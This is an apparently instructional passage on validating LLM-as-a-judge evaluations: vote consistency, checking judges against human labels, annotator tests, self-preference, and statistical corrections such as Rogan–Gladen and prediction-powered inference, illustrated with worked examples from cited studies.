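In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that failed a HealthBench criterion. The criterion passes a reply only if it does not ask the user for more information, and this reply consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply failed, then returned "true". In the main study, Haiku's HealthBench labels never changed between runs, so more runs would probably not have exposed a mistake like this. Rewording the criterion so that the meaning of "true" is obvious might prevent it.

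### Five runs are not five independent observations

Five runs over 200 items produce 1,000 votes, but these are not independent evidence about a model's score. If alpha is used as the correlation in the earlier formula for correlated votes, an alpha of 0.9 makes them worth only about 217 independent votes. A standard error calculated as if every vote were independent would then be less than half as large as it should be. As the judge becomes more consistent, the effective number of votes falls toward 200, the number from a single run.

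Different judges share errors too, so their agreement against a human label doesn't show who is right. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all contradicted a user's choice between two chatbots in 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements with users had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but each choice came from a single user, and according to the paper, some of those users may have picked the worse answer.

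### Split votes as a signal for review

Measuring stability is still worthwhile because it is cheap and needs no human labels. If a judge often gives different votes on the same item, many of its individual votes must be wrong, and a researcher can fix the setup before paying anyone to check them. Reviewers can also start with the items on which the votes split.

The largest tests of this idea concern models' answers, not judges' verdicts. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer several versions of finance questions, with changes such as new wording or reordered options. The answers were inconsistent in about 10% of cases. The models were wrong in 34% of the inconsistent cases and 6% of the consistent ones. Reviewing only the inconsistent cases would have found 40% of all errors, four times as many as reviewing a random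 tenth. The other 60% of errors were in consistent cases, and for most of these errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

Agreement can be a much weaker signal of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. For GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with about 65% of the remaining cases. The contrast was larger for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 28% of the high-agreement cases and about 62% of the rest. Researchers should therefore test how well agreement predicts correctness for their own judge before relying on it.

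The SummaC results allow a rough estimate for judges. If consistent and inconsistent summaries were equally common, in both the human labels and the judges' votes, the alphas and accuracies in *Rating Roulette* would imply these figures:

| Judge | Items with a split vote | Majority right on split items | Majority right on unanimous items | Share of errors on split items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
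| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 63% | 76% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 | 16% | 61% | 84% | 32% |

By this estimate, reviewing the 16% of items on which Qwen's votes split would find about a third of its errors, twice as many as reviewing a random sample of the same size. Reviewing the items on which Llama's votes split would find hardly more errors than a random sample would. Split votes seem most useful for a fairly good judge, but even such a judge makes most of its errors on items where its votes are unanimous.

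A split vote can also mean that the item is ambiguous. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates real disagreement among people from the judge's lack of information about what people think. More human labels can reduce only the second. In Lail's test, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs, and the researcher could then add human labels for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing pairs by the judge's estimated lack of information removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the more complex method had no clear advantage.

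The judge's reported confidence did not help in choosing. It averaged above 90 out of 100, although the predictions were off by about three times what sampling noise would explain. Reported confidence therefore can't be assumed to replace repeated votes.

Lail's distinction is also useful when reviewing splits. If two careful people agree that "about a week" is close enough to "seven days", the judge's "no" votes are errors. If they also disagree, the rubric needs a rule for such answers, and collecting more votes or labels won't provide one. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the unanimous items, and record whether each item they review was split or unanimous. A sample of only splits would make the judge look worse than it is and miss the mistakes it makes in every run.

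## Checking the judge against human labels

Reviewers can use split votes to decide which items to check first, but split votes don't measure how often the judge is wrong. Measuring that requires a sample of items that people have labelled independently of the judge. A simple random sample is often a poor choice because it may contain very few of the items where the judge could make its worst mistakes.

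### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Finish the rubric and the judge's prompt first. Items that helped to shape them will make the judge look better than it is, so leave them out of the sample.
2. Group the items by the judge's label and by the system that produced the output, then draw at random from each group. A judge can be fair to one system and lenient towards another, which an overall figure would hide.
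3. Have at least two people label every item. They should get the same rubric and source material as the judge, but not its verdict, the name of the system or each other's labels. Someone who sees a verdict first may simply go along with it.
4. Compare the judge with each person, and the people with each other, before anyone discusses a disagreement.
5. Let the raters settle their disagreements. Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity against the settled labels, with the counts behind them.

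*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) follows only part of this procedure. For each kind of question, the researchers drew 50 answers from each model they tested, without grouping them by the judge's label, and one person labelled them. The judge agreed with this person on 98% to 100% of the answers. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a second person would have given the same labels.

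### Why 100 random items reveal so few errors

Suppose 5% of a system's claims are unsupported. A random sample of 100 claims will contain about five unsupported ones, and roughly one sample in eight will contain two or fewer. If the judge correctly labels all five as unsupported, its true specificity could still be as low as 48%.

Sampling by the judge's label gives the raters more negatives to check. Suppose the judge labels 2,000 claims and flags 100 as unsupported. The raters check 50 flagged claims and confirm 40. They also check 100 accepted claims and find three unsupported.

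The judge's specificity on the full set is only 58%, although it flagged 40 of the 43 unsupported claims (93%) in this sample. The two figures differ because each flagged claim in the sample represents two claims in the full set, while each accepted claim represents 19. The full set therefore contains about 80 unsupported claims that the judge caught and 57 that it missed. The judge's sensitivity is about 99%.

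Even this estimate is rough, because three errors among 100 accepted claims are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%, which would put the specificity anywhere from 33% to 87%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted claims, so any extra human labels should go to them. The researcher can separately group accepted claims that had split votes or were flagged by a second judge, since these probably contain more errors. Each group then needs its own weight in the calculation.

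### GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra on the same claims

A judge can agree well with people and still miss most of what they object to, as happened with the data-center chat system EJAI. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues scored EJAI with GPT-4o and again with the much newer GPT-6 Astra. Four researchers, working in pairs, labelled a sample from 9 of the 21 groups of test queries. The sample included 185 factual claims, each labelled by two people.

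GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 90.0% of faithfulness labels, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other (88.6%). But it marked only 3.8% of the claims as unsupported, while the raters gave that label 9.5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the raters on 85.1% of labels and marked 13.5% of the claims as unsupported.

The published totals are enough to work out how many flags coincided:

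| Compared with a rater | Agreement | Share of the rater's flags matched | Share of own flags that the rater shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other rater | 88.6% | 14 of 35 (40%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 6 of 35 (17%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 15 of 35 (43%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

When one rater flagged a claim, the other rater was more than twice as likely as GPT-4o to flag it too. GPT-4o's high agreement with the raters comes from the many claims that nearly everyone accepted. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues consider a judge reliable if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. GPT-4o passes this test, but a judge that accepted every claim would also pass, with 90.5% agreement.

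Of the chance-adjusted statistics, Gwet's AC1 is higher for GPT-4o (0.89) than between the raters (0.86), but Cohen's kappa is lower (0.20 versus 0.34). Kappa is more consistent with the flags.

GPT-6 Astra matched a rater's flags about as often as the other rater did, but it also flagged many more claims that the raters had accepted. Eleven of the 25 claims it flagged involved the same dispute about scope, which recurred in different versions of the system's answers. Both raters had accepted all eleven. Comparing the other 14 claims with each rater's labels gives 28 comparisons, and the rater had also flagged the claim in 15 of them. If a new rule in the prompt made GPT-6 Astra accept the eleven disputed claims, its agreement with the raters would rise from 85.1% to about 91%.

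The choice of judge changed the published scores. On the main benchmark, faithfulness was 98.4% with GPT-4o as judge and 90.6% with GPT-6 Astra. The share of claims with a correct citation was 89.1% with GPT-4o and 84.4% with GPT-6 Astra. The system's corporate persona had the lowest faithfulness under both judges. Its score was more than five percentage points below that of an exchange in which the environmental persona spoke first under GPT-4o, but only 0.2 points below under GPT-6 Astra. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues report both sets of scores and treat neither as definitive, which seems right because the raters' flag rate lies between those of the two judges.

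For coverage, GPT-4o labeled all 43 sampled sub-questions as covered, so it missed all seven of the raters' "not covered" labels. It agreed with the raters on 91.9% of labels, but its kappa was zero because its label never varied.

GPT-6 Astra lowered the benchmark's coverage score from 100% to 91.7%, but there is little reason to think the lower score is more accurate. Its agreement of 84.9% and kappa of −0.08 imply that it marked three sampled sub-questions "not covered" that the raters had accepted. It also got the same seven labels wrong as GPT-4o, so its stricter judging appears to have added errors without correcting any.

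When two personas debated, GPT-4o labelled the second as substantively responding to the first in all 24 exchanges, for a reported score of 100%. The raters labelled eight of these exchanges and agreed with each other on every one, but GPT-4o matched them on only six. The raters must therefore have found no substantive response in the other two.

### Why binary agreement was fair in RECITE and near-perfect in Gestura

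*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) tested models that revise the rules on who may join a clinical trial. GPT-4o compared each revision with the rules the trial had adopted, scored it from 0 (no correspondence) to 4 (essentially identical), and separately labeled it correct or incorrect. Ten experts rated 160 revisions, which produced 200 pairs of human and GPT-4o ratings.

On the graded scale, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.694, within the range of 0.531 to 0.823 for agreement between experts. On the binary label, kappa was only 0.292, with a standard deviation of 0.286. Ro and Abbasi-Asl call the first result "substantial" and the second "fair", and use the graded score as their main measure.

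The two kappas aren't directly comparable because the weighted one, like interval alpha, counts small disagreements much less than large ones. GPT-4o could often differ from an expert by one level and still get a high weighted kappa. The comparison between experts is also based on few revisions, since with 200 ratings of 160 revisions, at most 40 could have been rated by a second expert.

The judge's instructions also defined the binary label poorly. They describe it only as "incorrect" or "correct", without specifying whether a revision with minor differences should pass. GPT-4o seems to have marked such revisions incorrect. When judging its own revisions, it gave 75.3% of them at least a 3, which means good correspondence with minor differences, and 25.0% a 4, but it labeled only 20% correct. An expert who accepted minor differences would have disagreed with it on many revisions, even if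 they noticed the same differences.

Which model looks best depends on whether the labels are binary or graded. Llama-3.1-70B had the most revisions labelled correct, at 38%, nearly twice as many as GPT-4o, but its average on the graded scale was lower than GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o did far better in Gestura, the study of hand gestures. Li and colleagues had four people label 200 of the system's answers, and reported a kappa of 0.982 between GPT-4o and the majority of the raters. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.775 to 0.964. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so GPT-4o's higher kappa doesn't show that it was better than the people. A fairer comparison would also test each rater against the majority of the others.

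The reported figures are also inconsistent. With a kappa of 0.982, there can be at most one disagreement in 200 binary labels. But Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o differed from the majority on 1.6% of answers, which is about three disagreements, and that it was 2 percentage points more lenient, which requires at least four. Ties between the four raters may have caused the statistics to be calculated on different sets of answers. Even four disagreements would be very few, though, so GPT-4o probably did agree closely with people.

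The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the tasks than from GPT-4o. In Gestura, the judge compares a short description, such as "approval", with a reference label. In RECITE, it compares the rules for a clinical trial, which average about 3,500 characters and contain many conditions, any of which could differ from the target. Gestura also derived its binary label from a defined scale, while RECITE asked for the binary label directly. Checking each condition of a trial separately, with a rule for minor differences, would make RECITE's task more like Gestura's.

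### May the judge stand in for a human rater?

High agreement with human labels isn't enough to show that a judge can replace a person, because people also disagree with each other. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose leaving out one human rater at a time and testing whether the judge matches the remaining raters' labels about as well as the omitted rater does. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

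Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same answers, and the test leaves Ana out. When the judge labels an answer "yes" and Ana labels it "no", the judge wins if Ben and Chloe both chose "yes", and Ana wins if both chose "no". The judge and Ana tie if Ben and Chloe disagree, or if the judge and Ana give the same label.

The test then compares two shares. One is the share of answers on which the judge wins or ties, and the other is the share on which Ana wins or ties. The judge beats Ana if the data support

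judge's share > Ana's share − ε

with statistical significance. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test repeats this for Ben and Chloe, with a correction for testing several raters. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them, which means two out of three.

For example, on 100 answers the judge might win five, Ana might win seven, and 88 might be ties. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 93% and Ana's is 95%. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge beats Ana with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01, even though it did slightly worse. A judge can therefore pass without being better than a person, because the test only checks whether it is good enough given its price.

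GPT-4o passed the test on six of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. It beat every rater on one of the six, a set of yes-or-no questions about how newspaper articles present climate change. On MT-Bench, none of the six judges, including GPT-4o, beat any of the experts.

Nearly every judge failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly every judge passed when it was above 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results. They should also report how well the raters agreed with each other, because simulations in the same study show that a judge passes more easily when the raters are careless.

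The basic test also has the weakness that made GPT-4o look good on EJAI. Calderon and colleagues point out that if 89% of items deserve the same rating, a judge that always gives that rating will pass, because most comparisons are ties. The same problem appears in the EJAI labels, although they come from only two raters per claim. Across all 370 comparisons, a judge that accepted every claim would win 21, lose 14 and tie the rest. It would win or tie 96% of comparisons, against 94% for the raters, so it would come out ahead even without an allowance.

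Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to items with a rare label, so that each label counts equally. With these weights, the always-accepting judge's share on EJAI falls to 80% and the raters' share rises to 97%, so the judge would fail even with the largest recommended allowance. Anyone using the test on faithfulness or coverage labels should use the weighted version.

A judge that passes the weighted test can still distort a score. When several people share the labelling, the errors of lenient and strict raters partly cancel out. A single judge applies the same bias to every item, so the researcher still needs to know its false positive and false negative rates.

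If only one expert is available, the test can use that person's labels as the standard. It then compares the judge and less expert raters against those labels to decide whether the judge or the raters should label the remaining items.

### Items with more than one defensible label

These comparisons assume that a rater who chooses "yes" considers "no" wrong. But a rater may find both labels reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that these forced choices can lead researchers to select the wrong judge.

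Suppose 100 replies give "about a week" where the reference gives "seven days", and the rubric has no rule about precision. The human raters and the judge all rate both labels as defensible for every reply. When forced to choose, the raters answer yes 80% of the time and the judge always outputs no, so they agree on only 20% of the replies. A judge that always output yes would reach 80% agreement without assessing the replies any better.

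Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters and judges for every label that could reasonably apply. If 50% of raters accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no" and 30% accept both, then 80% accept "yes" and 50% accept "no". Researchers can compare these two percentages with the judge's. If the same raters had to choose one label, 65% would choose "yes" if those who accept both picked at random, and 50% would if they all picked "no".

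More forced-choice votes wouldn't solve this, because an even split can mean either that half the raters firmly believe "yes" and half "no", or that all of them accept both and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can reveal which labels raters consider defensible only if the task has an option for every combination of labels a rater might accept. A yes-or-no task can meet this condition if it includes a "maybe" option and tells raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable.

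They tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factuality and toxicity. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen using the full sets of acceptable labels. For toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last on forced-choice agreement, but Mistral Small ranked first when the full sets were used.

Users of the labels can then decide how to count the doubtful items. A content filter might remove any comment that is toxic under one reasonable reading, while a benchmark might give a model credit for any defensible answer. The problem is probably smaller for short answers with a clear reference than for toxicity. It could still explain part of the disagreement on EJAI, where two raters chose different labels for 21 of the 185 claims. Because the raters had to choose one label for each claim, it's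 unclear how many of those disagreements were mistakes and how many were over claims where either label was reasonable.

### When GPT-4o judges its own family

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family (self-preference). GPT-4o-mini wrote EJAI's responses, so GPT-4o was judging a model from its own family. GPT-4o flagged far fewer claims than the raters did, but EJAI had no responses from another family for comparison, so this could be self-preference or general leniency. GPT-6 Astra, from the same developer, was stricter than the raters, so a shared developer doesn't always make a judge lenient.

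In RECITE, GPT-4o graded its own revisions alongside those of other models. On the graded scale, it gave Qwen2.5-72B 75.4% of the maximum score and itself 74.5%, although Ro and Abbasi-Asl describe GPT-4o as the best model on that scale. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, got only 67.3%. These scores show no obvious favouritism, but they can't rule it out. If experts had given GPT-4o's revisions 65%, for example, its own score of 74.5% would be inflated even though it didn't rank itself first.

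A test for whether GPT-4o favours its own model family should compare its labels with human labels separately for each system. If GPT-4o accepts 90% of its own family's answers and people accept 85%, while both accept 80% of another family's answers, the judge favours its own family by 5 percentage points.

Detecting a difference of this size takes many labels. If the judge and the raters disagree on about 10% of answers, 50 labelled answers per system give a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 300 per system.

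## Correcting and reporting the final score

The human labels used to measure a judge's errors can also be used to correct its overall score. The correction adjusts only the share of items labelled "yes". It might show that a model's accuracy is closer to 57% than to 50%, but it doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

### Why the reported share is biased

A judge says yes to the correct answers that it recognises and to the incorrect answers that it wrongly accepts. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then on average

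reported share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Only a perfect judge reports the right share of correct answers at every level. If 30% of a system's answers are correct, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will report 48%, made up of 27% correctly accepted and 21% wrongly accepted. If 95% are correct, it will report 87%. The judge therefore overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel for this judge only when the true share is 75%.

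Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the reported 48%, the formula gives 0.18 / 0.6, or 30%. W. J. Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

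### Correcting GPT-4o's scores on fire-safety law

The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, the statute benchmark from April 2026, was GPT-4o. It compared answers about South Korean fire-safety rules with official replies from the National Fire Agency, and returned 1 for an answer that was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive. Two of the researchers then rated GPT-4o's own answers, so in this check GPT-4o was both the judge and the system under test:

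| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85, and the specificity is 27.1 / 28.0, or 0.968. The corrected score is therefore

(0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 72.0%

The corrected score matches the human score exactly because the error rates come from the same table. The formula is useful when the judge scores something that people haven't labelled. If GPT-4o scored a new system at 50% with the same error rates, the corrected score would be about 57%.

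With these error rates, GPT-4o is "too strict" only for systems that get more than about 18% of answers right. It underestimates their scores and overestimates the scores of systems below that threshold.

### The confidence interval and the split of human labels

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, so a corrected score needs a wider interval than a raw one. Suppose the judge labels n answers and reports a share p. People have labelled m₁ correct answers, which give the sensitivity q₁, and m₀ incorrect ones, which give the specificity q₀. The standard error of the corrected score is then about

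√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a 95% interval, Lee and colleagues multiply this by 1.96. The plain formula is unreliable for small samples, so they first add one right and one wrong verdict to each human-labelled group, and about two yes and two no verdicts to the judged answers. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly.

The statute benchmark's table gives percentages without counts, so suppose that people had labelled 200 answers and marked 144 of them correct. If the judge marked 50% of a new system's 1,000 answers correct, the corrected estimate would be 57%, with an interval from about 50% to 63%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 47% to 53% and exclude the corrected estimate. Nearly two thirds of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from the human-labelled sample, so even with unlimited judged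 answers, the margin of error would shrink only from 6.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

The human labels needn't be split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

For the new system, this ratio is √(0.032 / 0.15), or 0.46, so 200 labels should cover about 137 correct and 63 incorrect answers. More labels go to the correct answers because the judge makes more of its mistakes there. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten answers of each type to get rough error rates, then using those rates to calculate the split.

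A rater has to label an answer to find out its type, so filling a quota of the rarer type can take many extra labels unless the answers come from an older set with known labels. Sampling by the judge's verdict is easier, but then the researcher must weight the groups, as in the previous section, before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini's judgments to estimate how often each of six models won, and a random tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

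### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

A researcher who can afford 200 human labels could also skip the judge and report the share of those 200 answers that people called correct. The variance of that share is θ(1 − θ)/m for m labels. Suppose that the judge instead labels an unlimited number of answers, with the same accuracy q on correct and incorrect ones, and the m human labels serve to correct it. For a large random sample of human labels, the variance of the corrected score is q(1 − q) / [m(2q − 1)²]. The judge therefore helps only if

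θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

| True share of correct answers | Judge accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 89.0% |
| 90% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 95.8% |

A better system requires a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues reported at ICML 2026 that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

Judging an answer against a reference is easier than predicting a user's preference. With its error rates on the fire-safety questions, GPT-4o would meet the condition for a system with a true score of 57%. Using 200 human labels to correct 1,000 GPT-4o labels would give a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. With unlimited GPT-4o labels, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points.

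*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, as can happen on hard tasks, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit may not apply to a judge with a good reference answer, because such a judge can be more accurate than the model.

### When error rates differ between systems

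A single estimate of the judge's error rates can be used for every system only if those rates are the same across systems. On the fire-safety benchmark, GPT-4o tended to reject correct answers that were more detailed than a short official reply, so its sensitivity may be lower for systems that write longer answers.

When both systems had the right legal documents, GPT-4o as judge scored its own answers at 59.0% and those of Exaone3.5-7.8B, a smaller model, at 47.3%. Correcting both scores with the same judge error rates gives 68.2% and 53.9%. But if the judge's sensitivity for Exaone's answers were 0.65 instead of 0.85, Exaone's corrected score would be 71.3%, higher than GPT-4o's. The published check of the judge can't rule this out because it covered only GPT-4o's answers.

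Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can fail. Two judges labelled answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject | Judge | True difference | Raw labels | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
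|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Math | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much larger, and its 95% intervals excluded the truth. The enlargement was unavoidable because, with shared error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can enlarge a difference but never reverse its direction. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate error rates avoided the false certainty, but in biology the interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

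Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In math, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied.

If the cause of the difference is known, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the score and the error rates together and limits the error rates to a plausible range. Both approaches still need some labelled answers from each system.

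### Prediction-powered inference

If people have labelled a random sample of a system's answers, a researcher can correct the system's score without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method. The researcher subtracts the human score from the judge's score on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the remaining answers.

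Suppose a judge labels 1,000 answers from one system, and people label a random 200 of them. People mark 57% of the 200 correct, and the judge marks 50% correct. On the other 800, the judge marks 52.5% correct. Since the judge was 7 points too low on the sample, we add 7 points to 52.5% to get a corrected score of 59.5%.

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) decides how much weight the judge deserves:

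corrected score = human share + λ × (judge's share on the unlabelled answers − judge's share on the labelled ones)

With λ = 0, this ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the unlabelled share of all answers multiplied by how much more often people approve the answers that the judge accepted than those it rejected. Suppose that, in the sample, people approve 97% of the accepted answers and 17% of the rejected ones. Then λ is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the corrected score is 57% + 0.64 × 2.5 points, or 58.6%. The methods compare as follows:

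| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 57.0% | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60.1% | ±6.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 59.5% | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | 58.6% | ±4.7 |

Matching PPI++ without the judge would take about 420 human labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the judge's labels are independent of the human sample. Using the 200 human-labeled answers to improve the judge's prompt would break this condition.

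*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, also ICML 2026) finds the same ranking. It proves that, with large samples and an imperfect judge that is better than chance, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible.

They also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often users of Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models. With human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they excluded almost no possible values. Both judges were poor at this task, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and a better judge would reduce the difference in width between the two methods' intervals.

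The summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* for general readers describes the prediction-powered approach as often, but not always, more reliable. Lee and colleagues show that if the human labels come from an older set with a different share of correct answers, prediction-powered inference is biased even when the judge's error rates haven't changed, while the Rogan–Gladen correction is not. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when each system has its own random labelled sample, and Rogan–Gladen is better when one labelled set is reused, but only with good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same across systems.

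The EJAI labels from the previous section show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can give impossible scores when J is small. If we treat each rater's label as correct, GPT-4o's J for faithfulness was only about 0.15, and the formula turns its reported 98.4% into 105%. It turns GPT-6 Astra's 90.6% into 103%. Prediction-powered inference gives 92.7% for GPT-4o and 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which narrows the gap between the two judges from almost 8 points to 2. These figures are rough because the raters' sample covered only some groups of queries.

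### The UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian models

A third approach models every label from people and judges together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression models in which the grader and the system both affect the score. For yes-or-no labels, such a model could be

log-odds of a yes = baseline + grader effect + system effect + grader–system effect

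The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. The grader effect shows how lenient a judge is compared with people. The grader–system effect shows whether the judge is more lenient towards one system, such as one from its own family. The models can also include terms for items or answer length. Because the models are Bayesian, each effect comes with a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate.

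Researchers can also use these models to find out why graders disagree. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in strictness, which alpha alone couldn't have shown.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data, and its ICML 2026 version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also relies on simulations. These simulations show what the models can represent, but not how well the models correct a real judge.

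A researcher also has to decide which effects are really biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a different method that removes a judge's preference for long answers. On news summaries, where people also rated longer ones higher, the method made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

Without labels for a new system, every method depends on what the researcher assumes will stay the same. For example, if the fire-safety judge gives a new system a score of 50%, the corrected score is 57.2% assuming sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is 59.9% assuming the average gap of 9.9 points between the judge and people stays the same, and 61.1% assuming the gap in log-odds does, as in the simplest Bayesian model with no grader–system effect. The researcher can find out which is closest only by labelling a sample from the new system.

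### Majority labels and clustered votes

The researcher must measure the judge's error rates using the same labelling procedure that produced the score. If the score uses the majority of five votes, the researcher should also take five votes on each human-labelled answer and compare the majority with the human label.

Question 5 in the algebra study shows why the correction should use the sensitivity and specificity of the majority vote, not those of a single vote. People marked 44.8% of the solutions correct, while the majority of ten GPT-4o votes marked 37.8% correct. Correcting that score with the majority's sensitivity of 0.72 and specificity of 0.90 gives 44.8%, which matches the human figure. Using the single-vote values of 0.79 and 0.86 would give 36.7%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected score.

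Repeated votes on the same item aren't independent observations, so five votes on each of 100 items give a sample size of 100 for the standard error, not 500. Likewise, 100 human-labelled answers with five votes each give 100 observations of the judge's accuracy.

Items can be clustered too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population and recommends standard errors that allow for groups of related questions. In the earlier example with ten sub-questions for each of 20 reports, the number of independent observations may be closer to 20 than to 200. Even without clustering, the usual intervals may be too narrow for samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns of this problem in benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

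The bootstrap over whole items or reports also works for corrected scores. Fiedler resamples the human-labelled answers and the other answers separately, then repeats the correction for each new set. When two systems answered the same questions, their answers to each question should stay together when resampling.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) applies the same principle to repeated answers. It collected three sets of answers from each model and judged each set three times, but based the interval on three independent samples, not nine. New answers changed the score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as new judgments did, so the paper recommends spending money on more answers before more judging.

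### What to report

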